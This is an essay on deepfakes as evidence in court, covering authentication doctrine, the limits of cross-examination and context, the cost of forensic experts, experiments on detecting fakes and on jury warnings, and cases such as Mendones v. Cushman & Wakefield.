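Some judges were enthusiastic about photography. In Franklin v. State (1882), Georgia's Supreme Court approved a photograph of a dead man's cut throat as evidence and could not imagine "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun".

Some people already knew that photographs could be faked. In the 1860s, William Mumler made portraits in which his sitters' dead relatives seemed to float above them, and experienced photographers who watched him work couldn't find the trick. The writer Oliver Wendell Holmes joked in 1861 about a retoucher who made a lady look ten years younger in her portrait. Holmes thought stereographs, pairs of photographs that together give an impression of depth, were much harder to fake. A mark added to one picture would appear to float in front of the scene unless the forger altered the other to match.

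Courts eventually came to treat photographs like paintings. In Cowley v. People (1881), New York's highest court reasoned that a skilled artist's portrait could help a jury if a witness testified that it was a good likeness, and that the same was true of a photograph. Lawyers call this use of a photograph pictorial testimony. In theory, the picture only illustrates what the witness says, so even a staged photograph can be used if the witness swears that it is accurate. The opponent can then dispute the picture by challenging the witness.

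Pictorial testimony doesn't work when no witness saw the event. In United States v. Taylor (1976), a bank's camera started only after the staff were locked in the vault, so no teller could say that the film matched the robbery. The court instead accepted other witnesses' accounts of how the camera worked, who had removed and kept the film, and how it was developed. Under this approach, called the "silent witness" theory, courts can accept a picture as proof of what it shows if someone can explain why the process that made it is reliable.

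In both approaches, the support for the picture came from outside it, as Diamantis and colleagues say. These cases show how courts admitted photographs, but not how many doctored ones they caught. Some courts also changed their rules as technology changed. When tape recorders spread, they adopted the demanding McKeever test, which required the party offering a recording to rule out tampering.

### Why people trusted photographs

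Cheng argues that people's trust in evidence depends on how hard it is to forge. People start with a rough idea of how often a kind of evidence is genuine, which he calls a base rate of trust. They accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, and counterfeits are rare partly because they are difficult and risky to make. They are warier of what a witness says in a lawsuit, because anyone can lie. When printing was expensive, a printed letterhead was better evidence of where a letter came from than handwriting was, but cheap colour printers made handwriting the better evidence.

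People came to trust photographs and recordings in the same way. A machine made them, so they were usually more objective than a witness, and a convincing fake took expertise and a lot of time. Cheng therefore thinks that jurors believed the witness because of the photograph, which is the reverse of the theory of pictorial testimony. If convincing deepfakes become common, the theory will become correct, because a picture will be only as credible as the person who vouches for it.

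Cheng doesn't think this requires new rules. He expects jurors to trust recordings less as they learn about deepfakes, and parties to go back to calling witnesses who can vouch for the recordings. Detection software or signatures added by phones may instead preserve some of that trust. He accepts that jurors may make mistakes in the meantime, but points out that they also trust eyewitnesses too much, and that courts mostly deal with this through cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions.

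The comparison with eyewitnesses partly supports the other side. Cheng notes that in State v. Henderson (2011), New Jersey's Supreme Court responded to the research on eyewitnesses by requiring a hearing before the judge as well as jury instructions. Some reformers want something similar for deepfakes.

Cheng's prediction also depends on jurors learning roughly how common fakes are. Banks and police regularly find counterfeit money, and he cites a Federal Reserve paper that estimates how much is in circulation. Nobody has comparable figures for fake exhibits, so jurors would have to guess from the news. They could easily guess too low, or so high that they reject nearly everything.

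Even jurors who correctly guessed the share of fakes could not tell which recordings were genuine. Suppose the share of fakes among some kind of recording rises from 1% to 20%, and the fakes are perfect. A sensible juror with no other evidence would lower their confidence in every such recording from 99% to 80%, including the genuine ones. Diamantis and colleagues regard this general distrust as the system working properly. It is rational, but it hurts people who have a genuine recording and little other evidence.

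### The woman who filmed her dog

Diamantis and colleagues illustrate their argument with a car crash. A woman films her dog doing a trick and accidentally records two cars colliding behind it. The video shows that the plaintiff had a green light. She wasn't watching the road, but she testifies that she hasn't changed the video, and the original is still on her phone.

AI could have produced every frame of the video, but the witness has no stake in the lawsuit, so it is hard to see why she would forge a video of a stranger's accident and commit perjury about it. Diamantis and colleagues think it would be absurd to exclude the video just because deepfakes are possible. A bare claim that it is fake should not count for much either. In their view, when people can falsify a kind of evidence, courts have responded with "not less evidence, but more".

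The example is convincing because the witness is very unlikely to be lying. If the plaintiff had made the video himself, his testimony would be much weaker evidence, because a forger would also swear that the video was genuine. Only cross-examination or other evidence could then help the court tell an honest plaintiff from a forger.

Diamantis and colleagues oppose excluding whole categories of recordings, but concede that if courts ever do, they should exclude only recordings from witnesses with a plausible motive to lie. That rule would cover a lot of disputed evidence, such as threatening voicemails, secretly recorded arguments between parents and photographs of damaged goods.

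Their demand for evidence of fakery is also hard to meet when fakes are perfect. If a fake video shows a man throwing a punch he never threw, he can't point to a flaw in the picture. He needs an alibi, footage from another camera or some sign that his accuser made the video. If he was at home alone that evening, he may have only his denial, which is weak evidence because a guilty man would also deny it.

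### Whether a deepfake is just another lie

In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Grimm accepts that courts have always seen fake evidence, but says they had never seen "fake evidence that so many people could produce so convincingly". Delfino said in the same report that treating deepfakes as ordinary forgery was an oversimplification. *Deepfakes in Court* (2024) also notes that fabrication used to require a fairly experienced technologist and now requires only an internet connection and basic skills. By contrast, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, said in Law360's report that courts seemed to be coping so far.

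Fakes can be cheap and still be comparable to lies, since lies have always been free. Their low cost becomes a problem if jurors still trust recordings as much as they did when faking them was expensive. Cheng thinks jurors will eventually stop doing so. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, worry that some recordings are so shocking that jurors won't be able to put them out of their minds, even if they suspect the recordings are fake.

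In one recording, a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks, but the school's athletic director had made it with AI. Some people who knew it was fake were still angry because it had stayed with them. They weren't jurors, and no judge had told them to disregard it, so the case is only suggestive. But the context argument holds only if jurors can both work out that a recording is doubtful and stop it from influencing them.

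Context helped in the same case. Investigators traced the email that spread the recording to a server connected with the athletic director, whose contract the school was not renewing. Forensic experts also found traces of AI in the file. The investigation took months, and by then the principal had lost control of his school and much of his reputation.

A more serious objection is that a forger can now fake the context as well. Someone who fakes a video of an assault could add text messages about it, a photograph from another angle and a medical bill. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, writes that people can use AI to invent supporting documents and online identities that stay consistent across platforms. He argues that courts and other institutions still rely on kinds of proof that were informative because they used to be hard to fabricate.

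More evidence therefore helps only if the forger didn't control all of it. The hospital's own copy of the bill is much better evidence than a copy from the claimant's phone, and a stranger's footage is better than a second clip from the same person. Holmes's stereographs were hard to fake because few people could alter two pictures consistently, but someone with a good image generator may find that easy.

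### Honest witnesses who are wrong

Grossman and Grimm give the example of a threatening voicemail. A witness recognises the defendant's voice, but the defendant says the plaintiff cloned it from a YouTube video.

Cross-examination may not help much if the witness honestly believes that the voice is the defendant's, because she has no motive to lie that questioning could expose and no false story to keep straight. The comparison with lying is weakest here, since a sincere witness who has heard a good voice clone is more like an eyewitness who confidently picks out the wrong man.

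A lawyer can still ask a witness who vouches for a recording how she knows it is genuine. If she only recognised the voice, she can't say whether the defendant ever made the call. A bystander who watched a fight can compare a video of it with her own memory, however realistic the video looks. Under the theory of pictorial testimony, the witness was supposed to have this kind of independent knowledge of the scene, but a witness who identifies a voice under Rule 901(b)(5) doesn't need it. Cheng expects a return to witnesses who vouch for recordings. That would protect courts only if the witnesses knew something about the event or about where the recording came from.

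Sometimes there is no such witness, as in the bank robbery, and sometimes the recording is needed because people don't trust the witnesses. Cheng notes that police forces adopted body cameras partly because people distrusted officers' testimony. If jurors stopped believing the footage, someone who said an officer had beaten him would again have only his word against the officer's.

Cheng warns that jurors may initially trust people from marginalised groups less. He considers deep disagreement about whom to trust a greater danger to courts than deepfakes, and one that rules of evidence can't fix. But his solution to deepfakes is to rely more on trust in witnesses, so this problem also counts against it.

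Diamantis and colleagues discuss a related worry from the philosopher Regina Rini, who argues that people are more truthful because they know someone may be recording them. If recordings lose their credibility, liars have less to fear, and testimony could become less truthful just as courts come to depend on it more. Diamantis and colleagues reply that testimony is much older than recording and will outlast this change. That is surely right, but courts could still make more mistakes than they do now.

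### Who can afford to investigate

Delfino (2025), in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, says that a forensic expert can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Fees can be much higher in high-profile cases, according to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own costs, including expert fees, even if it wins. In Crawford Fitting Co. v. J.T. Gibbons, Inc. (1987), the Supreme Court limited what federal courts can award for the winner's expert to small attendance and travel fees, unless Congress has authorised more. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but the parties typically share the bill.

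Delfino gives the example of Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania mother whom the authorities accused of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. She couldn't afford to have the files examined, and a private firm offered to do it free only after her case attracted press attention. The pictures turned out to be real, according to Grossman and Grimm, although a jury still convicted her of harassment for the messages she sent with them. Without the publicity, she might have had no way to disprove the deepfake claim.

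This objection is stronger against relying on forensic tests than against relying on context. A tenant who faces a $3,000 claim won't spend $20,000 on an expert, even if she is certain that the landlord's photographs are fake. An expert who examined only the file could not detect a perfect fake anyway. By contrast, it costs little to ask for the original phone, or to ask who else was in the room. But people without lawyers often don't know which questions to ask, and they may need a court order to get a telephone company's records or examine the other side's phone.

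The problem is probably worst in civil cases. In criminal cases, federal judges can authorise public money for an expert if the defendant can't afford one, though the defence lawyer has to ask and explain why the expert is necessary.

### Disputes without a working adversary

Diamantis and colleagues rely on the adversarial trial to bring out the context of a recording. But many disputes end without a trial, or involve an opponent who can do little to establish that context.

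When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment. The court generally treats the claimant's factual allegations about liability as admitted, so the claimant may not need any evidence of fault, real or fake. Fake evidence could still inflate the damages. It could also lead to the default judgment itself, for example if a forged photograph persuaded the court that somebody had delivered the papers to the defendant's door. The defendant can ask the court to reopen the case, but may not hear about it until the claimant tries to collect.

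Judges also decide some urgent applications after hearing only one side. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without notifying the other side if sworn facts show that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. State courts issue emergency protection orders in domestic violence cases in a similar way. A court could therefore order someone out of his home because of a cloned voice, and he could not deny making the threats until a later hearing. Demanding much more evidence at the start would be dangerous, because many applicants face a real threat and have only a recording.

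In small claims courts, both sides may be present, but usually neither has a lawyer and the procedure is informal. The judge may only glance at a photograph on someone's phone. People in the Montreal experiment rejected about half of the real receipts, so a judge who relied on appearance could easily make the wrong decision. The judge can make up for some of the missing cross-examination by asking to see the original file, the messages sent at the time and the shop's record of the sale.

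Plea bargaining is probably the most important gap in this argument. In Missouri v. Frye (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas produced 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. In most of these cases, no lawyer cross-examines the witness who would have vouched for a recording. An innocent defendant may know that a video is fake and still plead guilty, because he expects a jury to believe it and the prosecutor is offering a much shorter sentence. His decision depends on how convincing the video looks and what his lawyer can find out about it before the offer expires.

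A fake could also affect a case without anyone offering it as evidence. In a 2024 dissent that Diamantis and colleagues quote, a Kansas judge feared that police would soon try to persuade suspects to give up their right to silence by showing them fabricated images that place them at the crime scene. The prosecutor could then use any resulting confession at trial without mentioning the image.

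## Studies of discussion, context and warnings

The argument that courts can rely on context depends on what jurors do with a doubtful recording. Most detection experiments can't show this, because people judge clips alone. A few studies have added discussion, testimony or warnings. Groups seem to detect fakes somewhat better than individuals, but a video often influences people even when they know it is fake.

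### A Reddit community that looks for fakes

Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI post pictures and videos and argue about whether AI made them. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, measured how often they were right, using posts that members submit as guessing games. The poster, who knows the answer, sends it privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes the answer and a score for the comments so far, from 0 if everyone thought the item was real to 1 if everyone thought it was AI-generated. Elmas counted a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI". Only 285 of the 898 guessing posts had both a confirmed answer and enough comments for a score.

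The community was right about 72.3% of those items. It recognised 95 of the 119 synthetic ones (80%) but also judged 55 of the 166 real ones (33%) to be synthetic. It was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to call a real item real as to call a synthetic one real. For one person in the Montreal photograph experiment, the same ratio was 1.86, though the items were different.

Elmas also had AI models extract individual verdicts from comments that gave reasons. Of the 594 clear verdicts, 66% were right. Elmas reports that always answering "real" would have scored higher, at 69%, but 130 of the 205 posts were real, so it would have been right for only 63% of them.

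The published figures imply that these commenters caught 78% of the fakes, about as many as the community did, but rejected roughly 45% of the real items. Discussion may therefore have helped mainly by clearing genuine pictures. But the forum requires reasons only from people who say an item is AI-generated, so comments with reasons probably overstate how readily individual members suspect fakes. Members can also read earlier comments before writing their own, so some of their agreement may be imitation.

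Sometimes one member settles the question by finding the original source. Only 3.9% of the comments with reasons cited such a search, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions did. Elmas takes this as a sign that discussion filters out weak arguments and keeps strong ones. A simpler explanation is that a group has more chances to find the source. If 3.9% of comments cite one, about a fifth of six-comment discussions will include at least one such comment, without any filtering. Jurors couldn't use this method, because judges tell them not to do their own research, so the lawyers would have to find the source and present it.

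Forum members also became more suspicious of real items, and the odds that they would call one AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. They seem to have caught more fakes too, so overall accuracy did not fall significantly, although Elmas writes in the introduction that it declined. A year of practice on fakes may mostly make people more likely to call any item fake.

### A mock jury and a video of an airstrike

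The TRUE project at Swansea University came closer to a real trial. In September 2023, it staged a mock war crimes trial with experienced barristers and a former judge of the International Criminal Court, according to Swansea University's *TRUE project holds landmark mock trial to test jurors' trust*. The prosecution said that the fictional defendant, a Saudi pilot, had bombed a street in Yemen and then returned to bomb the rescuers. Its main exhibit was a real video from Twitter that seemed to show the second strike. An analyst from Bellingcat, an organisation that investigates online material, had verified the video and faced cross-examination about it. The defence argued that jurors should be wary of a video filmed by an unknown person.

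For *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht showed mock jurors a recording of a trial and transcribed their deliberations. They report that juries generally accepted the video evidence as authentic because they trusted the expert, but hesitated to rely on it because the person who filmed it could not testify. The juries spent most of their time on whether the evidence was strong enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

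Deepfakes and manipulation were not central to the jurors' discussions. Some jurors may still have mentioned them, but any who did would have been at least partly prompted by the defence's earlier attack on the video's source.

These jurors asked where the video came from and who vouched for it, roughly as the context argument predicts. In *Judge and Jury Perceptions of Open Source Evidence*, McDermott Rees and Hausknecht (2026) also interviewed international judges, and found that factfinders wanted corroboration and considered whether a source might be biased. But the airstrike video was genuine, so the jurors were right to accept it, and the exercise can't show whether they would have rejected a fake. Jurors who rely on an expert will also usually repeat the expert's mistakes.

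Discussion can remove some kinds of prejudice. In *Trial by Social Media*, researchers showed nine groups of mock jurors comments about a defendant, while three other groups saw only information about the trial. Negative comments led to more guilty verdicts before the groups talked, but not afterwards. However, jurors may find it easier to talk each other out of strangers' opinions than out of something they have all watched.

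### Speeches by famous politicians

The best evidence on sound and picture is *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). They ran five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, mostly using real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the first experiment, actors imitated the two men's voices, and software matched the lip movements to the words. The third experiment used computer-generated voices instead of actors.

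| What participants received | Accuracy when actors voiced the fakes | Accuracy when computers voiced the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People did better the more they could see and hear, contrary to the fear that video makes a lie more believable than text does. The difference between the two columns can't be attributed to the voices alone, because participants in the first experiment also knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer each time. The second experiment compared the voices more directly, using the same speeches on video. Participants identified 83% of the fakes with actors' voices and 72% of those with computer-generated ones.

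Nearly all Americans know how these two men talk, but knowing what they were likely to say helped very little. Recruited participants scored only 57% on transcripts, and 41,313 people who found the first experiment online scored 43%. Knowing how they sound helped more. In the fourth experiment, people told a president's voice from an actor's about 80% of the time. They identified the actor 85% of the time from sound alone, but only 75% of the time when the same voice accompanied genuine footage. A false voice might likewise be harder to detect when a forger puts it over a real video of the defendant.

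Groh and colleagues did not include unfamiliar speakers, so these results don't show how much familiarity added. Later work partly supports the results. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 adults judged videos and listed the cues they used. Successful judgements often combined appearance, voice and intuition. But sound made much less difference in Cooke and colleagues' experiment, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of transcript, sound and video with the latest generators.

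The fifth experiment is the most relevant to a juror who has no reason to suspect a fake. Groh and colleagues did not mention fabrication to the 200 participants and asked only what came to mind after each speech. Participants expressed suspicion in 32.4% of their responses to deepfake videos with sound and about 6% of their responses to real ones. With sound alone, the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%. Most responses to the fakes therefore expressed no suspicion, even though the fakes showed two of the most familiar people in the country.

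People were about five times as likely to suspect a video unprompted when it was fake as when it was a real speech, so their suspicion was useful evidence. If one juror in twelve says unprompted that a video looks wrong, the others have some reason to listen. The same remark about an audio recording would be much weaker evidence.

### Confessions that viewers know are fake

Jurors who have watched a video of a confession should ignore it if the other side then proves it is fake, because a fabricated confession is not evidence of guilt. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people ignore a video when told it is fake.

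In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe while somebody secretly filmed him in a bar. To make the deepfake, the researchers replaced one actor's face with another's. A control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning impossible to say.

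The first experiment had 175 participants. Some were warned beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The warned participants gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations. Some of them may not have believed the warning, but the 52 who said that the video was fake also averaged 0.87. More than half of these said that the official was guilty and cited the content of the video as a reason.

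The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a genuine video of the same confession and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the average guilt ratings, and the control group's average was −0.29.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as convincing as the genuine confession. The specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect by a little over 60%. The third experiment used a different story and a video that AI had generated from scratch, in which a vegan influencer seemed to admit eating meat. The warning lowered belief in her guilt from around 2 to 1.04.

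Participants who accepted that a video was fake often relied more on what they saw in it than on the warning. In the first experiment, 62% of them pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, and 42% mentioned the warning. This could be a problem in court if the fake has no visible defects and jurors have only an expert's testimony that it is fake.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the whole story was invented. Film viewers call a character guilty without believing the events are real, and some participants may have judged guilt in the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. An average rating near "maybe yes" is also much weaker than a vote to convict.

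### Accusations by a fake witness

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with larger samples and more of a case for participants to consider. In each, 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman saying she had recognised the driver as a local politician. Some first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was therefore likely to be false.

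The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the warning still gave higher guilt scores than those who had never seen the video. In the first experiment, the warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in viewers' scores, while a change of accent accounted for only 1%. The researchers expected a British audience to trust a witness with an Indian accent less, but participants trusted her more, perhaps because they noticed flaws more easily in a familiar accent.

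The second experiment also tested an attack on the witness's character, like one a cross-examiner might make. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and the attack removed only about half of the effect the video had when she was introduced as a doctor and viewers received no warning.

Attacking the woman in a deepfake is odd, because she never said the words. In court, a lawyer would challenge whoever made the video or offered it as evidence, which Spearing and colleagues did not test. They suggest that people kept relying on the accusation partly because the warning removed the only suspect without offering another explanation for the accident. If so, a defence lawyer who can say who was driving, or who made the fake and why, may do better than one who proves only that the video is false. The warning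 also said only that the video was "likely" to be false, so some remaining suspicion was reasonable.

Known fakes also influence people outside criminal cases. In an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, fact-checks reduced belief in deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the damage to their reputations, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Most of the effects faded within a week, but that would not help a defendant if the jury began deliberating the same day. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes deepfakes in which Trump took back false statements about wind energy. They made viewers' beliefs more accurate, though nearly 80% of participants recognised them as fake. That result is less troubling than a fake confession influencing jurors, because a speech can contain a good argument whoever wrote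 it, while a confession has value as evidence only if the person really made it.

### Doubts about genuine recordings

Warnings can also harm the side that presents a genuine recording. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not make participants significantly more likely to say that the video was fake. They seem to have become less willing to rely on the video even though they had not decided that anything was wrong with it. Telling them falsely that the genuine video was a deepfake reduced the rating to 1.29.

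Groh and colleagues found something similar when they showed people an obvious deepfake at the start of the fifth experiment. It raised false suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 percentage points. Correct suspicion of fakes rose by 7.4 points, but that increase was not quite statistically significant. A lawyer who opened a trial with a striking demonstration of deepfakes could similarly make jurors more suspicious of an exhibit, whether it was real or fake.

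A bare denial may also make people doubt real footage. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly German students, real footage of American politicians slurring their words. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and others read an apology. Those who read the denial rated the video about one point higher on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated).

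An apology admits that the video is real, though, so it may have lowered the other group's suspicion. No group read no statement at all, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the denial. Grohmann and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues, which included such a group and found little benefit from calling a video fake. In court, a party who claims under oath that a video is fake has to answer questions about that claim, which may make a false denial less effective.

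### Training

A report described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) calls for specialised training for judges and jurors. Training has improved accuracy in some experiments, including the one in which Kamali and colleagues gave intelligence analysts a lesson. Elmas cites a 2025 experiment by Chen, Seo and colleagues in which three ways of teaching people about synthetic faces all helped, though the faces came from StyleGAN, an older generator.

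Some of the large gains may be misleading. Groh and colleagues mention an experiment in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. The experiment used 25 deepfakes and only 4 real videos, so a person who called everything fake would have scored 86%. The training could have produced the whole improvement just by making people more suspicious, even if they got no better at telling fake videos from real ones.

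The Swansea team found that telling participants how well they had done left their accuracy unchanged and made them more suspicious of later videos. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) points out that most studies measure people's first judgements but not how corrections change later ones. A test of juror training would therefore need plenty of genuine recordings, including poor-quality ones, and should report false alarms separately.

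Andrew Lewis and colleagues told some of their 1,093 British participants that at least one video in a series was altered, but these participants still had limited ability to pick it out, according to PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*.

### Witnesses whose memories change

A fake recording can affect a trial before any juror sees it. Lawyers sometimes use video to refresh a witness's memory. Judge Erica Yew of Santa Clara County told Thomson Reuters that courts now have to worry about video that would instead "modify or change or corrupt" that memory.

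Memory is easy to alter. *Face/Off* recounts a classic experiment in which people watched a car accident and later estimated the cars' speed. They gave higher estimates if the question used the word "smashed" rather than "hit", and more of them remembered broken glass that was never there.

Doctored video can make people remember doing things they never did. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers showed participants edited clips that seemed to prove they had performed certain actions, and told them the truth a few hours later. Participants were then much less likely to believe they had performed the actions, but many of their mental images still felt like memories. In a 2009 paper cited by Spearing and colleagues, Nash and Wade used doctored video to elicit false confessions.

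Evidence is mixed on whether deepfakes create more false memories than text does. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which 6% of participants remembered an invented news event after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a better-quality deepfake. But Groh and colleagues cite another study in which deepfake videos produced no more false memories than text did. Remembering a news story is also different from remembering an event one witnessed, such as a fight outside a bar. *AI-Generated Media and the Erosion of Trust in Legal Settings*, a review of this research, found no direct tests of whether generative AI can distort memory and elicit false confessions.

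A witness with an altered memory would be as sincere as one fooled by a cloned voice, and jurors may not know to look for the error. *Evaluating witness testimony* describes a 2006 survey in which 94% of 64 memory experts agreed that memories include information people learn after the event. Lay people's beliefs about false memories often differ from the experts'. It would help to ask when a witness first saw the recording, and whether she had described the event to anyone before then.

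### What a judge could tell the jury

Courts have begun to consider jury instructions about AI. Cyberjustice Laboratory describes draft instructions to consider reliability and bias, and reports a concern that stressing the risks too much would make jurors distrustful. The experiments support this concern. If every trial began with a general warning, some parties would probably lose the benefit of genuine recordings, even ones nobody had challenged.

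An instruction about one disputed exhibit seems better. The judge could explain the dispute and remind jurors to consider who made the recording and what other evidence supports it. The judge should not suggest that the exhibit is fake, which is for the jury to decide, because a false warning also weakened the genuine confession.

Telling jurors to disregard a proven fake is likely to work only partly. Between a third and a half of the video's effect remained despite the strongest measures in the second experiments of Clark and Lewandowsky and of Spearing and colleagues. Keeping the video from the jury would avoid the effect altogether. A judge who learns mid-trial that jurors have watched a fabricated confession would therefore have good reason to consider starting again with a new jury. These inferences come from studies of online warnings, however, and a judge who explains in person why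 a video is fake may have much more authority than an anonymous label on a screen.

### Courtroom conditions that no experiment has reproduced

No published experiment seems to have given mock juries a deepfake exhibit, let them deliberate to a verdict, and compared them with juries that saw a genuine version. The TRUE project included lawyers, an expert and deliberation, but no fake. Clark and Lewandowsky used fakes, as did Spearing and colleagues, but participants in both studies answered alone after a few minutes.

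Several other conditions seem to be untested. Researchers have not measured how jurors respond when a witness swears that a deepfake is genuine and a lawyer cross-examines her, or when two forensic experts disagree about the file. They have not compared a judge's instruction to disregard a deepfake with no instruction. They also have not tested whether a witness who knows the defendant well can tell his voice from a clone made with current technology, or whether jurors accept a fake more readily because a judge has admitted it.

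The number of people and the time required may be part of the reason. Jurors on the same jury influence each other, so each jury counts as one result. Suppose 60% of juries accepted the genuine version of an exhibit and 40% accepted the fake. Researchers would need about 97 juries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or more than 2,300 people in juries of twelve. Each jury would have to sit through the trial and then deliberate, whereas an online participant can judge a clip in a few seconds.

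## Court cases and the survey of federal judges

Researchers know which recordings in their experiments are fake, while in a court case often only the person who made the recording knows whether it is fake. But court cases include conditions that the experiments leave out, such as sworn witnesses, opposing lawyers and penalties for lying. The table lists six cases that involved a fabricated recording or an allegation of one.

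| Case | Disputed material | Outcome | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield (California, 2025) | Video statements from a witness | Judge found them fake | Appearance, and comparison with another video of the witness |
| United States v. Hernandez (Texas, 2026) | Material from an informant | Informant admitted guilt | The guilty plea |
| State v. Amyda (Iowa, 2026) | Video of a sexual assault | Jury could see it | The victim's recognition of details |
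| Matter of M.S. (New York, 2026) | Videos of alleged child sexual abuse | Court found too little proof | Matching the room was not enough |
| DeMissie v. Ford (Nevada, 2026) | Police and casino footage | Court found no alteration | Evidence from the footage's keepers, which nobody rebutted |
| R. v. Medow (Ontario, 2025) | Police footage | Court rejected the claim of fakery | No evidence supported the claim |

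### A fake witness in a housing dispute

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued Cushman & Wakefield, a real estate company, in Alameda County, California. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, although Briefly's headline, *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*, attributes the filing to lawyers. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and filed exhibits that included video statements from supposed witnesses. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected someone had used generative AI to create or alter nine of the exhibits.

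At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones mentioned that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. This strengthened Kolakowski's suspicion, as EDRM reports. In July she ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and explain why she should not end their case. On 9 September she ruled that two of the videos were deepfakes and dismissed the lawsuit as a sanction. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted the part of her order that describes the signs of fakery:

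- The woman in the two videos bore only a passing resemblance to the same witness in a third video. Her accent, rhythm of speech, gestures and expressions were very different.
- She spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and did not pause where a person normally would.
- Her mouth movements did not match the words.
- In some still pictures, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background from a home security camera.

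Kolakowski also noticed that the footage looped. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes a fuzzy face that barely moved except for its lips and repeated its movements after a jarring cut.

Metadata, the information stored with a file about how a device made it, played a smaller part. Maridol Mendones's explanation depended on Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features. Kolakowski pointed out that these features need at least an iPhone 15 Pro and iOS 18 (quoted in eDiscovery Today, 2025), but the metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. This undermined Mendones's explanation but didn't show that the video was fake. Taken at face value, the metadata indicated that an ordinary phone camera had recorded it. People can edit metadata, however, and Kolakowski said she was only assuming it was true.

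Kolakowski caught the deepfake mainly by looking and listening, but she had advantages over the volunteers in most experiments. She could compare the fake with a seemingly genuine video of the same woman, and the fake was very bad. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, called it one of the worst deepfakes ever. Kolakowski also remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic. Her difficulty with those exhibits is probably a better guide to how judges would cope with a competent forger.

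According to Briefly, the plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved that AI made the video, and she refused on 6 November. The Canadian Judicial Council cites the case but warns judges not to rely on their own eyes, because better technology may remove the flaws that expose deepfakes today. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the council's published guidance for judges on AI and evidence.

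The judge was also the one who noticed the problem. In Mach's *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (2026), the Canadian litigator Emily Hazlett finds this interesting but worries about what will happen once such warning signs are no longer visible.

### An innocent person indicted in Texas

In the Texas case, an informant gave federal authorities false audiovisual evidence, and an innocent person soon faced an indictment. The informant later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, describe the case in a memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

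They do not say that the informant used AI. A judge mentioned the case in reply to questions about deepfakes, so AI may have been involved, but the informant could also have staged a scene or edited a real recording with ordinary software. Either way, the case illustrates how fabricated evidence could go unchallenged early in a prosecution, because a federal indictment normally comes from a grand jury, which hears the prosecutor's evidence without a defence lawyer present.

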